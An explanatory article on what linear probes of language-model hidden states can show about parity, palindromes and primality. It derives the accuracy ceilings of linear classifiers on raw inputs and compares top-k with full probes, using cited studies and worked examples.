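# Linear probes for parity, palindromes and primality: what accuracies near 50 percent can show

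## What a linear probe tests, and the three properties

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they reveal some property of the input. Most probing of language models has dealt with properties of language, such as parts of speech, sentence length or sentiment. Parity, being a palindrome and primality differ from these in that a short program can decide each exactly, but a classifier that weighs the input symbols one by one learns very little about them. Experimenters usually make the two answers equally common, so guessing scores 50 percent. A score of 51 or 52 percent may then mean that the model does not compute the property, that a linear classifier cannot find it in the activations, or only that the test set was small.

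### Hidden states and the probe

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or groups of digits) and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, transforms what has arrived there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the output of layer ℓ as

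h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after attention has made its contribution. Each layer adds something to a running total. The hidden state is the value of that total at one layer and one token position, so a model with 24 layers that processes 8 tokens produces 192 hidden states.

The choice of token position matters. Most language models work from left to right, so the hidden state at position t depends only on the first t tokens, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. In a string of eight random bits, the first seven give no information about the parity of all eight, so no hidden state before the last bit can hold any. The last position is therefore the natural one to probe for parity. Researchers commonly probe either the last token or an average over all tokens, and neither is always better. EleutherAI, a research group that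 works on open language models, found that averaging worked better on one collection of text-classification data sets and the last token worked better on another.

The probe itself is a logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each of its d coordinates, b is a constant, and y is 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it does not. The probe answers "yes" when p exceeds one half, which happens exactly when w·h + b is positive. A single flat surface therefore separates the hidden states it labels "yes" from those it labels "no". Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels as much probability as possible, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

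*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the "probe" as a general tool for image networks and compared it to a thermometer that takes readings at many places without affecting what it measures. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces the same idea in language research to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors.

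Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. In practice the optimiser still makes a difference. EleutherAI got better probes on averaged hidden states with LBFGS than with AdamW, so when a probe fails by a small margin, the optimiser may be the reason.

### One string, from text to score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the hidden states of a frozen model reveal the parity of 8-bit strings. The model has 24 layers and 512 coordinates per hidden state. The string 10110101 has five ones, an odd number, so its label is y = 1. The researcher feeds it to the model with spaces between the bits, because a tokenizer may otherwise merge several bits into one token. The researcher then saves the hidden state at the position of the last bit in one chosen layer, say the twelfth. That vector of 512 numbers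 and the label form one example.

Half of the 256 possible 8-bit strings have odd parity. An 80/20 split leaves 205 strings for training and 51 for testing. Suppose the fitted probe gives w·h + b = 0.4 for the test string 10110101. Then p is about 0.60, so the probe predicts "odd", which is correct. The score is the share of the 51 test strings that the probe classifies correctly. Twenty-six correct predictions give 51 percent and 27 give 53 percent, so one string changes the score by about two percentage points.

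The probe must be scored on strings that were not used to fit it. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a set-up with one data set for estimating the probe's parameters and a separate one for evaluating it. The probe in our example has 513 parameters and only 205 training examples. In 512 dimensions, a flat surface can perfectly separate 205 vectors in general position whatever their labels, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss, so perfect training accuracy would mean nothing here. Alain and Bengio warn of the same danger and suggest giving the probe fewer features. Using longer strings also helps because it provides more possible examples, with about 10^30 strings of 100 bits.

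### Parity, palindromes and primes

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines all three properties as yes-or-no tasks with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The paper is about learning short programs from a few hundred labelled examples. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the rule that makes the fewest errors on the given examples. The definitions work just as well for probing.

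The parity of a bit string is odd or even depending on how many ones it contains, or y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) mod 2. A k-bit parity counts only the ones at k chosen positions. If the chosen positions in 10110101 are the second, third and seventh, the bits there are 0, 1 and 0, and the parity is odd. A k-bit parity is harder to learn when the positions are unknown, because there are so many possible choices. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 positions out of 100.

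Parity has a different meaning for written numbers, where it depends only on the last digit. The number 181 is odd because its last digit is odd. The two senses can disagree on the same string. As a bit string, 11 has even parity because it contains two ones, but as a binary numeral it is three, which is odd. A probe that finds the parity of written numbers may need only the identity of the last token, so its success is no evidence that a probe can find the parity of bit strings.

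A palindrome, such as 10100101, reads the same forwards and backwards, so the first symbol equals the last, the second equals the second to last, and so on. Random strings make poor negative examples because most of them have several mismatched pairs. Singhal and colleagues instead build a palindrome and flip one bit in its first half. Flipping the fourth bit of 10100101 gives 10110101, the string from the example above, which keeps nearly all the local patterns of the original.

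In a palindrome of even length, every bit occurs twice, so the number of ones is even, and flipping one bit to make a negative makes that number odd. The palindromes in such a data set are therefore exactly the strings with even parity. A probe could score 100 percent on "palindrome" by detecting parity, even if nothing in the model had compared the two halves of the string. A careful experiment would also include negatives with two flipped bits, which have even parity.

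A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The number 181 is prime, but 187 is not, because it equals 11 × 17. Balancing the classes is essential here because only about one 100-digit number in 230 is prime, so a classifier that always answered "not prime" would be right more than 99 percent of the time on such numbers drawn at random. No prime of more than one digit ends in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8, so Singhal and colleagues use only numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. This removes the easiest shortcut, but others remain, such as using the sum of the digits to identify multiples of 3. Classifiers given only the raw digits do somewhat better than chance.

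Researchers like these properties because the labels are exact, whereas human annotators can disagree about the sentiment of a sentence, and because a program can generate unlimited fresh examples. Once the shortcuts are removed, single tokens also reveal little about the label. Parity is the extreme case, because in random strings any set of bits that omits even one relevant position is statistically independent of the label. A probe that succeeds on held-out strings must therefore be using information that combines many tokens. Since the probe only adds up coordinates, the model must have done most of the combining.

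### Present, readable, used

Saying that a model "represents parity" can mean that information about parity is present in the hidden state, that a linear classifier can read it from that state, or that the model uses it to produce its output. These claims differ greatly in strength.

Presence is the weakest claim, because the input always determines the label, so a hidden state that determines the input also determines the label. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the hidden state does determine the input in standard left-to-right transformers. With probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts never produce the same hidden state at the last token, and training by gradient descent preserves this. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, which found no two prompts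 with the same hidden state. The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, and coarse enough rounding can make two prompts' hidden states identical, but for practical purposes the last hidden state contains all the information in the prompt.

The information that a hidden state h carries about a label y is I(h; y) = H(y) − H(y | h), the uncertainty about y minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A balanced yes-or-no label has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing h removes all of it, so the hidden state carries the full bit. This holds for parity, palindromes and primality, even in an untrained network, because the theorem also covers the starting weights. It also holds for the parity of the prompt's SHA-256 digest, a 256-bit code that a cryptographic function computes and that looks random to anyone who does not run the function. A hidden state can therefore carry full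 information about a label without the model understanding how the label is computed.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) reaches a similar result for language models. Under a mild assumption, their word representations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. The paper concludes that researchers should use the best probe they can find, without artificial limits. That advice doesn't help with algorithmic properties, because the best possible probe would reconstruct the prompt, count the ones and score 100 percent on any model.

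A probe tests readability, and its score is meaningful because the probe is limited to a linear classifier. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it readable by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph is useful to somebody standing in front of the lion. Later layers of a network cannot add information about the input, yet in ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, probe error fell from 99 percent on the raw image to 31 percent at the last block, because the network had put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use. Even an untrained network can make information more readable. In a small network for handwritten digits whose weights were all still random, probes on later layers had an error of 2 percent, compared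 with 8 percent for probes on the input. A probe on an untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful comparison.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, and a probe's accuracy cannot establish this. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which every example in a model's training data had the same value of some property, so the property was useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the hidden states. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) draws the distinction more generally. He argues that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A street map of Toronto also carries information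 about the ink at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because nobody uses that information when navigating by the map.

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the hidden state and observing the output. One method, amnesic probing, removes the probe's direction from the hidden state by replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, then runs the rest of the model. If the model answers parity questions less accurately, the information along that direction mattered. If its answers stay the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the same information may also be stored elsewhere in the model.

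Barez and colleagues, summarizing the current view of probing, treat high accuracy as evidence that a property is decodable and recommend using probes to generate hypotheses for causal experiments. They say low accuracy means either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough, and that researchers should not conclude from it that a property is "not encoded". Belinkov quotes less careful papers from 2017 and 2018 that took a low score as a sign that the information was absent. For parity at the end of a string, the injectivity theorem all but rules out that the information is absent. A low score still doesn't show whether the model has computed parity in some form that a linear classifier misses or has not computed it at all.

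### Three meanings of "top-k"

Results on these tasks often carry labels such as "top 4" and "full", which do not always refer to probes. For a top-k probe on neurons, the researcher ranks all d coordinates of the hidden state by some selection rule, keeps the best k and fits the linear probe to those alone. A top-4 probe therefore has four weights and a constant, while the full probe uses every coordinate.

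The same ranking can run over the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second, separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. An encoder turns h into a longer vector z, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. With 512 coordinates and an eightfold expansion, the dictionary has 4,096 features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that single features correspond to recognisable concepts more often than single neurons do. A top-k probe then uses k entries of z, and "full" may refer to all 4,096 features or to the original hidden state, depending on the study.

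In top-k tuning, k is the number of final layers that are fine-tuned. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned the last 2, 4 or 8 layers of pretrained language models, or the full model, together with a new output classifier at the final position. This training changes the hidden states themselves, so it is not probing. It also adjusts far more than the three numbers in a top-2 probe, since the last two layers of Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models in the experiment, contain more than a hundred million weights. "Full" here means that every layer is trainable, and is unrelated to "full parity", the paper's name for parity over all the bits of the string. No published study seems to have probed the frozen hidden states of one model for parity, palindromes and primality together, so readers could easily mistake these fine-tuning scores for the missing probe results.

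## What a linear classifier scores on the raw input

The input baseline, which is the accuracy a classifier reaches from the raw symbols alone, is a better comparison for a probe than the 50 percent that a coin toss scores on a balanced data set. If a linear classifier can score 75 percent by adding and subtracting the bits of a string, a probe that scores 70 percent on hidden states gives no reason to credit the model with anything. The baseline depends on whether the task is parity, palindromes or primes, on how the experimenter built the negative examples, and on how the classifier is trained.

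### Parity and the number of ones

The smallest case is the parity of two bits, or XOR (exclusive or), which is odd for 01 and 10 and even for 00 and 11. Suppose w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b were positive for exactly the two odd strings. For 01 and 10 this requires w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. For 00 and 11 it requires b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These two sums contradict each other, so every linear classifier gets at least one of the four strings wrong. The rule x₁ + x₂ > ½ gets only 11 wrong, so the best possible score is three out of four.

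If all but two bits of a string are fixed, the parity of the four possible strings is the XOR of the two remaining bits, or its opposite. A linear classifier gets at least one string wrong in each such group of four, so it cannot score above 75 percent on the parity of two or more bits.

For long strings the ceiling is lower, and a simple rule reaches it. The rule counts the ones and gives one answer if there are at least t of them and the other answer if there are fewer. This is a linear classifier with equal weights on all bits. Among the strings with fewer than t ones, those of even parity outnumber those of odd parity by

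Σ_(j=0 to t−1) (−1)^j C(n, j) = (−1)^(t−1) C(n−1, t−1),

where C(n, j) is the number of n-bit strings with exactly j ones, and a negative result means that odd parity is more common. The sum collapses to one term because C(n, j) = C(n−1, j) + C(n−1, j−1), so neighbouring terms cancel. Over all strings the two parities are equally common, so the strings with t or more ones have an equal surplus of the opposite parity. A rule that gives the more common answer on each side is therefore right on 2^(n−1) + C(n−1, t−1) of the 2^n strings, an accuracy of

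1/2 + C(n−1, t−1) / 2^n.

The best t is in the middle. For even n, the accuracy is then 1/2 + C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1), which is 63.7 percent for 8 bits, 62.3 percent for 10, 58.8 percent for 20 and 54.0 percent for 100. The advantage over 50 percent is roughly 0.4/√n.

For even n, flipping every bit gives a quicker way to see where the advantage comes from. In a 10-bit string, the flip leaves parity unchanged but turns four ones into six, and it moves any string without exactly five ones to the other side of the cut. The rule gives the two strings in each such pair different answers, so it gets exactly one right, or 386 of these 772 strings. The remaining 252 strings have exactly five ones and therefore odd parity, and a cut just below five gets all of them right. The total is 386 + 252 = 638 correct answers out of 1,024.

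When only k of the n positions matter, the same formula applies with k in place of n, because the classifier can give the other positions a weight of zero. For 3-bit parity, the best linear rule is a majority vote on the three relevant bits, predicting "even" if at least two of them are 1 and "odd" otherwise. This is right for six of the eight combinations, or 75 percent. For 10-bit parity, the maximum is 62.3 percent, however long the string is. A classifier can reach these scores only if its weights reflect which positions matter.

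No other choice of weights does better. Neighbours, meaning two strings that differ in one bit, have opposite parities, so a classifier that gives both the same answer gets exactly one right. It can do better than 50 percent only on pairs of neighbours where its answers differ. Every string has n neighbours, so the overall accuracy is at most one half plus half the share of neighbouring pairs on which the answers differ.

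A random path through the strings gives a bound on that share. The path starts at the string with the lowest score w·x and flips the bits one at a time in random order until all have changed. No flip lowers the score, so the answer changes at most once along the path. At step j the path is equally likely to cross any of n·C(n−1, j−1) neighbouring pairs. Each neighbouring pair therefore lies on the path with probability at least 1 / (n·C(n−1, m)), where m is (n−1)/2 rounded down. Since the expected number of changes is at most one, the answer can change on at most n·C(n−1, m) of the n·2^(n−1) pairs. Half of that share is C(n−1, m) / 2^n, which equals the counting rule's advantage.

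The result agrees with a more general bound by Aspnes, Beigel, Furst and Rudich, which *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits* (2018) restates. If a classifier takes the sign of a polynomial of degree t in the bits, its correlation with the parity of m bits is at most a constant times t/√m. A linear classifier is the case t = 1.

Higher degrees help because they allow more cuts. A rule that switches its answer at several neighbouring counts gains C(n−1, t−1) / 2^n in accuracy for each cut t. For 100 bits, two cuts in the middle give 58 percent, ten give about 84 percent and twenty about 98 percent. With all n cuts, the gains add up to one half and the rule computes parity perfectly. *Real Advantage* (Razborov and Viola, 2012) uses the same fact to build a polynomial that is correct on all strings whose number of ones lies within a constant times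 √n of the middle, which covers nearly all strings. Similarly, if a network's hidden state contained a separate feature for "at least t ones" for every t, a linear probe could add these features with alternating signs and score 100 percent on parity.

The threshold degree of a function is the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the right answer on every string. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC0* (2019) traces the study of threshold degree to Minsky and Papert's 1969 work on perceptrons, an early kind of linear classifier. They proved that parity on n bits has threshold degree n, the highest possible. If a polynomial's sign gives the parity of every string, averaging the polynomial over all orderings of the bits leaves a polynomial in the number of ones alone, which must change sign n times between 0 and n and so must have degree at least n.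 Anthony (2026), in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree*, proved that nearly all functions of n bits have a threshold degree of n/2, rounded up or down if n is odd.

### Why logistic regression does not find the threshold

A logistic regression fitted to the raw bits of 100-bit strings will not get 54 percent accuracy, even with unlimited data. It minimises log loss rather than maximising accuracy. With z = w·x + b, the log loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−z)) if the label is "yes" and log(1 + e^z) if it is "no". A classifier that always gives both labels a probability of one half has a log loss of log 2, or about 0.693.

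For parity no linear classifier can improve on that constant. Each bit of a random string equals 1 half the time, and this stays true when the parity is known, provided that the parity covers at least two bits. The class means, the average vectors of the odd and the even strings, are therefore identical. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a concept from a model's hidden states, proves that equal class means leave a linear predictor nothing to gain. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Log loss is convex in z. With ℓ for the loss and μ for the shared mean,

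E[ℓ(w·x + b, y) | y] ≥ ℓ(w·E[x | y] + b, y) = ℓ(w·μ + b, y).

The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every string the same score, w·μ + b. Averaged over the two labels, this loss is at least log 2. Setting w = 0 and b = 0 gives exactly log 2, so that choice is optimal.

On XOR, a linear classifier can have higher accuracy than a coin flip but a worse log loss. The rule x₁ + x₂ > ½ gets three of the four strings right. With z = x₁ + x₂ − ½, each of those three has a loss of 0.474. The rule gets the string 11 wrong with a score of 1.5, for a loss of 1.701. The average is 0.781, which is worse than the 0.693 from predicting a probability of ½ for every string. Making the weights smaller brings the loss closer to 0.693 but never below it. Because logistic regression minimizes log loss, it predicts ½ for every string, even though this rule is right on 75 percent of them.

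The theorem covers every convex loss, including the squared error of ordinary regression and the hinge loss of a linear support vector machine, so other standard ways of fitting a linear classifier have the same problem. To find the counting rule, a researcher would have to search for the cut with the highest accuracy, or already know to try the number of ones.

*LEACE* also proves the converse, that the class means must be equal if the best linear predictor under log loss is a constant. For balanced classes, this follows from the gradient. At w = 0 and b = 0, the derivative of the log loss with respect to w is (μ₀ − μ₁)/4, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the examples with and without the property. If the means differ, moving w slightly in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

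Both directions hold for any vectors with finite means, including hidden states. If a logistic probe on hidden states cannot get its loss below log 2 even with unlimited data, this shows only that the average hidden state is the same for odd and even strings. The hidden states may hold no information about the parity, as when every string produces the same one, or they may determine it completely. In the latter case, another linear classifier may even separate odd from even strings with an accuracy well above 50 percent.

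The theorems in *LEACE* concern convex losses and average scores, not accuracy, so the abstract's claim that the method "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept" is easy to misread here. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which tests such removal methods on the embeddings of large pretrained models, makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when both classes have the same mean score. For 3-bit strings, the average number of ones is 1.5 for both parities, yet a random string of even parity has more ones than a random string of odd parity 56 percent of the time. For strings of even length, the AUROC of the count is exactly 0.5, although a well-chosen threshold on the count still gives more than 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy,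 log loss and AUROC can therefore give different impressions of the same set of scores.

With limited data, the fitted weights are not exactly zero, because the class means of a sample differ a little by chance. On long strings these weights are noise, and the test score is near 50 percent. On short strings the score can be far lower. A linear classifier trained on three of the four XOR strings can fit all three, but it then always gets the fourth wrong, so its test accuracy is zero.

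A weaker version of this affects any data set that contains every string of some length. The class means are equal over the full set, so if the odd strings in the training part have more ones in some position, the odd strings in the test part must have fewer. The classifier therefore learns a tendency that is reversed in the test part. With 205 of the 256 8-bit strings for training and 51 for testing, as in the earlier example, the expected score of a logistic regression on the raw bits is near 35 percent by a rough calculation, about 15 points below the 50 percent baseline a researcher might assume.

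### Palindromes with one flipped bit

The palindrome data of Singhal and colleagues also have equal class means. Each bit of a random palindrome equals 1 half the time, and flipping one bit in the first half to make a negative example leaves that half as random as before. A logistic regression on the raw bits therefore does no better than chance, however much data it has.

A linear classifier with better weights scores 75 percent. It gives each bit in the first half a weight of +1 and each bit in the second half −1, so its score s is the number of ones in the first half minus the number in the second. A palindrome has s = 0. Flipping a 0 to a 1 in the first half of a palindrome makes s = 1, and flipping a 1 to a 0 makes s = −1. The rule "not a palindrome if s > ½" is right on all palindromes and half of the negatives.

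The palindrome 10100101 from the earlier example has two ones in each half. Flipping its fourth bit gives 10110101, which has three ones in the first half and two in the second, and the rule correctly rejects it. Flipping its first bit gives 00100101, which has a single one in the first half and two in the second, and the rule wrongly accepts it. Moving the cut to −½ and reversing the answers would make the rule reject 00100101 but wrongly accept 10110101.

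Seventy-five percent is also the maximum. When all the bits outside one mirrored pair are fixed and match their partners, the pair's four possible values give four strings. The string is a palindrome if the pair is 00 or 11, and a negative with one flip if it is 01 or 10. This is XOR again, so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four right. If every position in the first half is equally likely to be flipped, these groups of four cover the whole data set evenly, so the 75 percent limit applies to the whole set.

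The highest accuracy a linear classifier can reach on the raw bits falls as the strings get longer for parity, but not for palindromes. On 100-bit strings, a probe accuracy of 70 percent would be below this limit for palindromes but far above it for parity.

A linear classifier can score 100 percent on palindromes if its features record whether each bit agrees with its mirror image. Let aᵢ be 1 if the i-th bit agrees and 0 if it does not. A string of n = 2m bits is a palindrome exactly when a₁ + … + aₘ = m, so the classifier only has to check whether the sum exceeds m − ½. This works for any choice of negatives. When the negatives are palindromes with one bit flipped, logistic regression can find the rule because the class means also differ: each aᵢ is always 1 for a palindrome and averages 1 − 1/m for a negative. Computing the features is the hard part, because each one is the negated XOR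 of two bits and a model would have to compute m of them, though it could do so in parallel.

When negatives have one flip, a network can also reach 100 percent more simply by computing |s|, which is 0 for every palindrome and 1 for every negative. This takes two simple units, one for the positive part of s and one for the negative part. A model that only counted the ones in each half would then appear to recognise palindromes. Using negatives with two flipped bits, which would stop a probe from relying on parity, only partly prevents this. In half of them on average, one flip adds a one and the other removes one, so s stays at 0 and the count can't distinguish them from palindromes. In the other half, s is 2 or −2, so |s| still distinguishes them. An experimenter can remove these cases by always flipping one 0 and one 1.

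### Primes and small divisors

A linear classifier can often tell primes from composites by the last decimal digit alone. Suppose half the examples are 100-digit primes and half are random composites of the same length. Every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but only about 40 percent of the composites do. A classifier that answers "prime" for those four endings is right on all the primes and about 60 percent of the composites, so its accuracy is about 80 percent. This rule is linear if each possible last digit has its own coordinate, and logistic regression finds it easily because the class means differ. With the same encoding, a linear classifier can tell whether a number is odd or even with 100 percent accuracy.

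Restricting both classes to those four endings, as Singhal and colleagues do, removes this shortcut. Primes and the remaining composites are both spread almost evenly over the four endings, so the last digit alone gives 50 percent. The other digits are no more helpful individually. Primes become slightly rarer as numbers grow, so a 100-digit prime is a little more likely than a 100-digit composite to start with a 1, but a classifier can gain only about 0.05 percentage points from this.

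*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) proves a similar result for groups of digits. The theorem applies to numbers written in a prime base p, such as binary, and to conditions that fix some sum of digits modulo p. Primes satisfy such conditions as often as other numbers do, within a small error, unless the condition restricts the last digit. In binary, for example, primes have an odd and an even number of ones about equally often. The theorem does not cover base 10, or divisibility by 3 in binary, which depends on a sum of digits modulo 3 rather than 2.

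The remaining shortcut is divisibility by small primes. No large prime is a multiple of 3, but about a third of the composites in the restricted data are. A classifier that labels multiples of 3 "composite" and everything else "prime" is right on all the primes and a third of the composites, or 67 percent overall. If it checks several small primes p, the share of composites it mislabels as prime is approximately the product of (1 − 1/p) over those primes, and its accuracy is one minus half that product.

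| Divisors checked | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67% |
| 3 and 7 | 71% |
| 3, 7, 11 and 13 | 76% |
| all primes below 100 | 85% |
| all primes below 1,000 | 90% |

A linear classifier can combine these divisibility checks if each has its own feature, because a single strong negative weight can make the answer "composite". But it cannot compute the checks from raw digits. A number is a multiple of 3 when its digit sum is, so the answer switches back and forth as the sum grows, much as parity does with the number of ones. For 100-digit numbers, the best single threshold on the digit sum improves accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point.

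The scores in the table are therefore useful for interpreting a probe's score on hidden states, not as a baseline for raw digits. A probe that reaches 67 percent on the restricted data is using information that a linear classifier could not get from the digits, but the model may have computed only the remainder after division by 3, and even a score of 85 percent would not require a primality test.

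Experimenters could remove all of these steps by using products of two large primes as negatives. They would then have to match the leading digits of the two classes, because the leading digits of products of random primes are not evenly distributed.

Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, measured such a shortcut in trained networks. He worked with the Möbius function μ(n) and its square. μ(n) is 0 if a square greater than 1 divides n; otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Its square is 1 for "squarefree" numbers and 0 for the rest. He was trying to avoid an obvious trick, in which a network given n itself can learn to recognise multiples of 4, 9 and 25 and predict "squarefree" for everything else, which is right about 96.7 percent of the time.

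He gave the networks only the remainders of n after division by each of the first 100 primes, to hide divisibility by squares. He trained small four-layer transformers with about ten million parameters on 1.8 million numbers below 10^13 and tested them on another 200,000. The transformers predicted whether a number was squarefree with 70.64 percent accuracy, compared with 60.79 percent for always answering "squarefree".

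Nearly all of the networks' success came from whether n was even. To find the source of the improvement, Lowry-Duda removed inputs, and a network given only the remainders modulo 2 and 3 still reached 70.1 percent. About 81 percent of odd numbers are squarefree, but only about 41 percent of even numbers are, because half of even numbers are multiples of 4 and so not squarefree. Guessing "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is therefore right 70.3 percent of the time.

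Lowry-Duda's results on μ(n) itself show that the meaning of a score near 50 percent depends on the data. With three possible answers, the networks scored 50.98 percent, well above the 39.2 percent for always answering 0. When he restricted the data to squarefree numbers, for which the answer is always +1 or −1, the accuracy stayed about the same. But guessing would now also score about 50 percent, and the networks could not distinguish +1 from −1. Lowry-Duda calls the similarity of the two scores a numerical coincidence.

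Pozdnyakov's main theorems support the second finding. He proves that when a network of any depth and width starts from random weights and learns by a noisy form of gradient descent, its chance of predicting μ(n) noticeably better than a constant answer goes to zero as the inputs get longer, unless the training effort grows faster than any polynomial. The result holds whether the input is given as remainders or as the digits of n in a prime base. It assumes a particular encoding of the input as points on a circle, so it doesn't cover a transformer with learned embeddings, although Pozdnyakov expects such a model to fail too. The sign of μ matters for primality because it is negative for a prime, which has one prime factor, and positive for a product of two different primes, which has two.

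### Measuring the baseline in practice

The most direct input baseline for a linear probe is the same logistic regression, with the same training and test strings but raw tokens in place of the hidden state. Each position gets one coordinate for every token that can appear there. This baseline accounts for uneven digit frequencies, class imbalance and the reversal on small complete data sets, which a fixed 50 percent baseline does not. It does not capture the counting rule for parity or the difference between the halves of a palindrome, so the calculated ceilings are worth reporting beside it.

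The ceiling also depends on the tokenizer. If it groups the bits into fours, a 100-bit string becomes 25 tokens, and a linear classifier can give each of the 16 possible tokens a weight based on its parity. The problem then becomes the parity of 25 items, which raises the ceiling from 54.0 to 58.1 percent. If a whole 8-bit string were a single token, the classifier could store the answer for each string and would score 100 percent on those in its training set.

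A probe on the average of the token vectors could also apply the counting rule with a single threshold, even before the first layer, when the model has not yet computed anything. At that point, every 0 is represented by one fixed vector and every 1 by another, so the average over the string moves along a straight line as the number of ones grows. In models that add position vectors, these shift the average by a constant. A probe on the last position alone, before the first layer, scores exactly 50 percent for parity because the vector there depends only on the last bit.

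Singhal and colleagues report results for nonlinear classifiers trained on raw inputs, including random forests, boosted decision trees and a support vector machine with one of three nonlinear kernels. These methods can use combinations of bits, while a linear classifier only adds up a weighted value for each bit. The 83.6 percent that boosted trees reached on 100-bit palindromes therefore does not contradict the linear ceiling of 75 percent.

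The result on primes is harder to explain. The boosted trees scored 61.8 percent on 10,000 test numbers of 100 digits after training on only 100 examples. If the experimenters sampled both classes evenly, rules based on a few digits should score very close to 50 percent, and 100 examples are far too few for the trees to learn a test for divisibility by 3. One possible explanation is that some digit appeared more often in one class of the sample than in the other. Counting the digits at each position in each class would show whether this happened and whether a probe on hidden states could be using the difference.

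## A probe on k features against a probe on all of them

A linear probe on a hidden state with 2,048 coordinates can use all of them or only k. Researchers compare the two scores to judge how widely the model distributes information about a property, and if four coordinates do as well as 2,048, the information seems to be in those four. The comparison also depends on the number of training examples, the rule for choosing the k coordinates, and the set of coordinates available. With a few hundred examples, the full probe can score far below a probe on the single top-ranked coordinate, even though that coordinate is among its inputs.

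### Choosing the k features

A top-k probe uses the same training and test examples as a full probe. The researcher scores every feature using only the training examples and keeps the k features with the highest scores. The researcher then fits a new logistic regression to those k features and measures its accuracy on the test examples. The refit is necessary because weights fitted with all 2,048 features are usually wrong for the few that remain.

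The simplest score is the difference of class means,

s_j = |average of feature j over the positives − average of feature j over the negatives|.

Another way to score feature j is by its mutual information with the label, which also captures nonlinear relationships. This can be a drawback when the probe is linear. In the palindrome data with one flipped bit, for example, the difference between the numbers of ones in the two halves determines the label, so it has the highest possible mutual information. But its average is the same in both classes, so a logistic regression cannot use it.

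Both rules assess each feature separately, so they can miss features that are useful only in combination. If feature A is the label plus a lot of noise, and feature B is the same noise without the label, then B has equal class means and carries no information about the label on its own, but A − B equals the label. A third rule can find such pairs. The researcher fits a probe on all the features with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to zero, and ranks the features by the size of their weights.

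Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, compared these rules and added two more. Adaptive thresholding fits a probe to a large set of features, keeps those with the largest coefficients, refits, and repeats with ever smaller sets, so each cut takes account of what the remaining features can do together. Optimal sparse probing searches directly for the best set of k features. There are about 730 billion ways to choose 4 features out of 2,048, too many to test, but a method from mathematical optimisation can rule out most sets without testing them. This was still slow, so the researchers first cut the candidates to the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and stopped each search after a minute. The search often hit that limit for larger k, so not every result is guaranteed to be optimal.

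They applied the rules to seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to more than 100 properties of text, such as its language, a word's part of speech or a named person's occupation. The table gives average F1 scores on held-out data. F1 combines precision, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that it finds. Most of the tasks had far fewer positives than negatives, so these scores are not comparable with accuracies on balanced data.

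| Selection rule | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| Coefficient size | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

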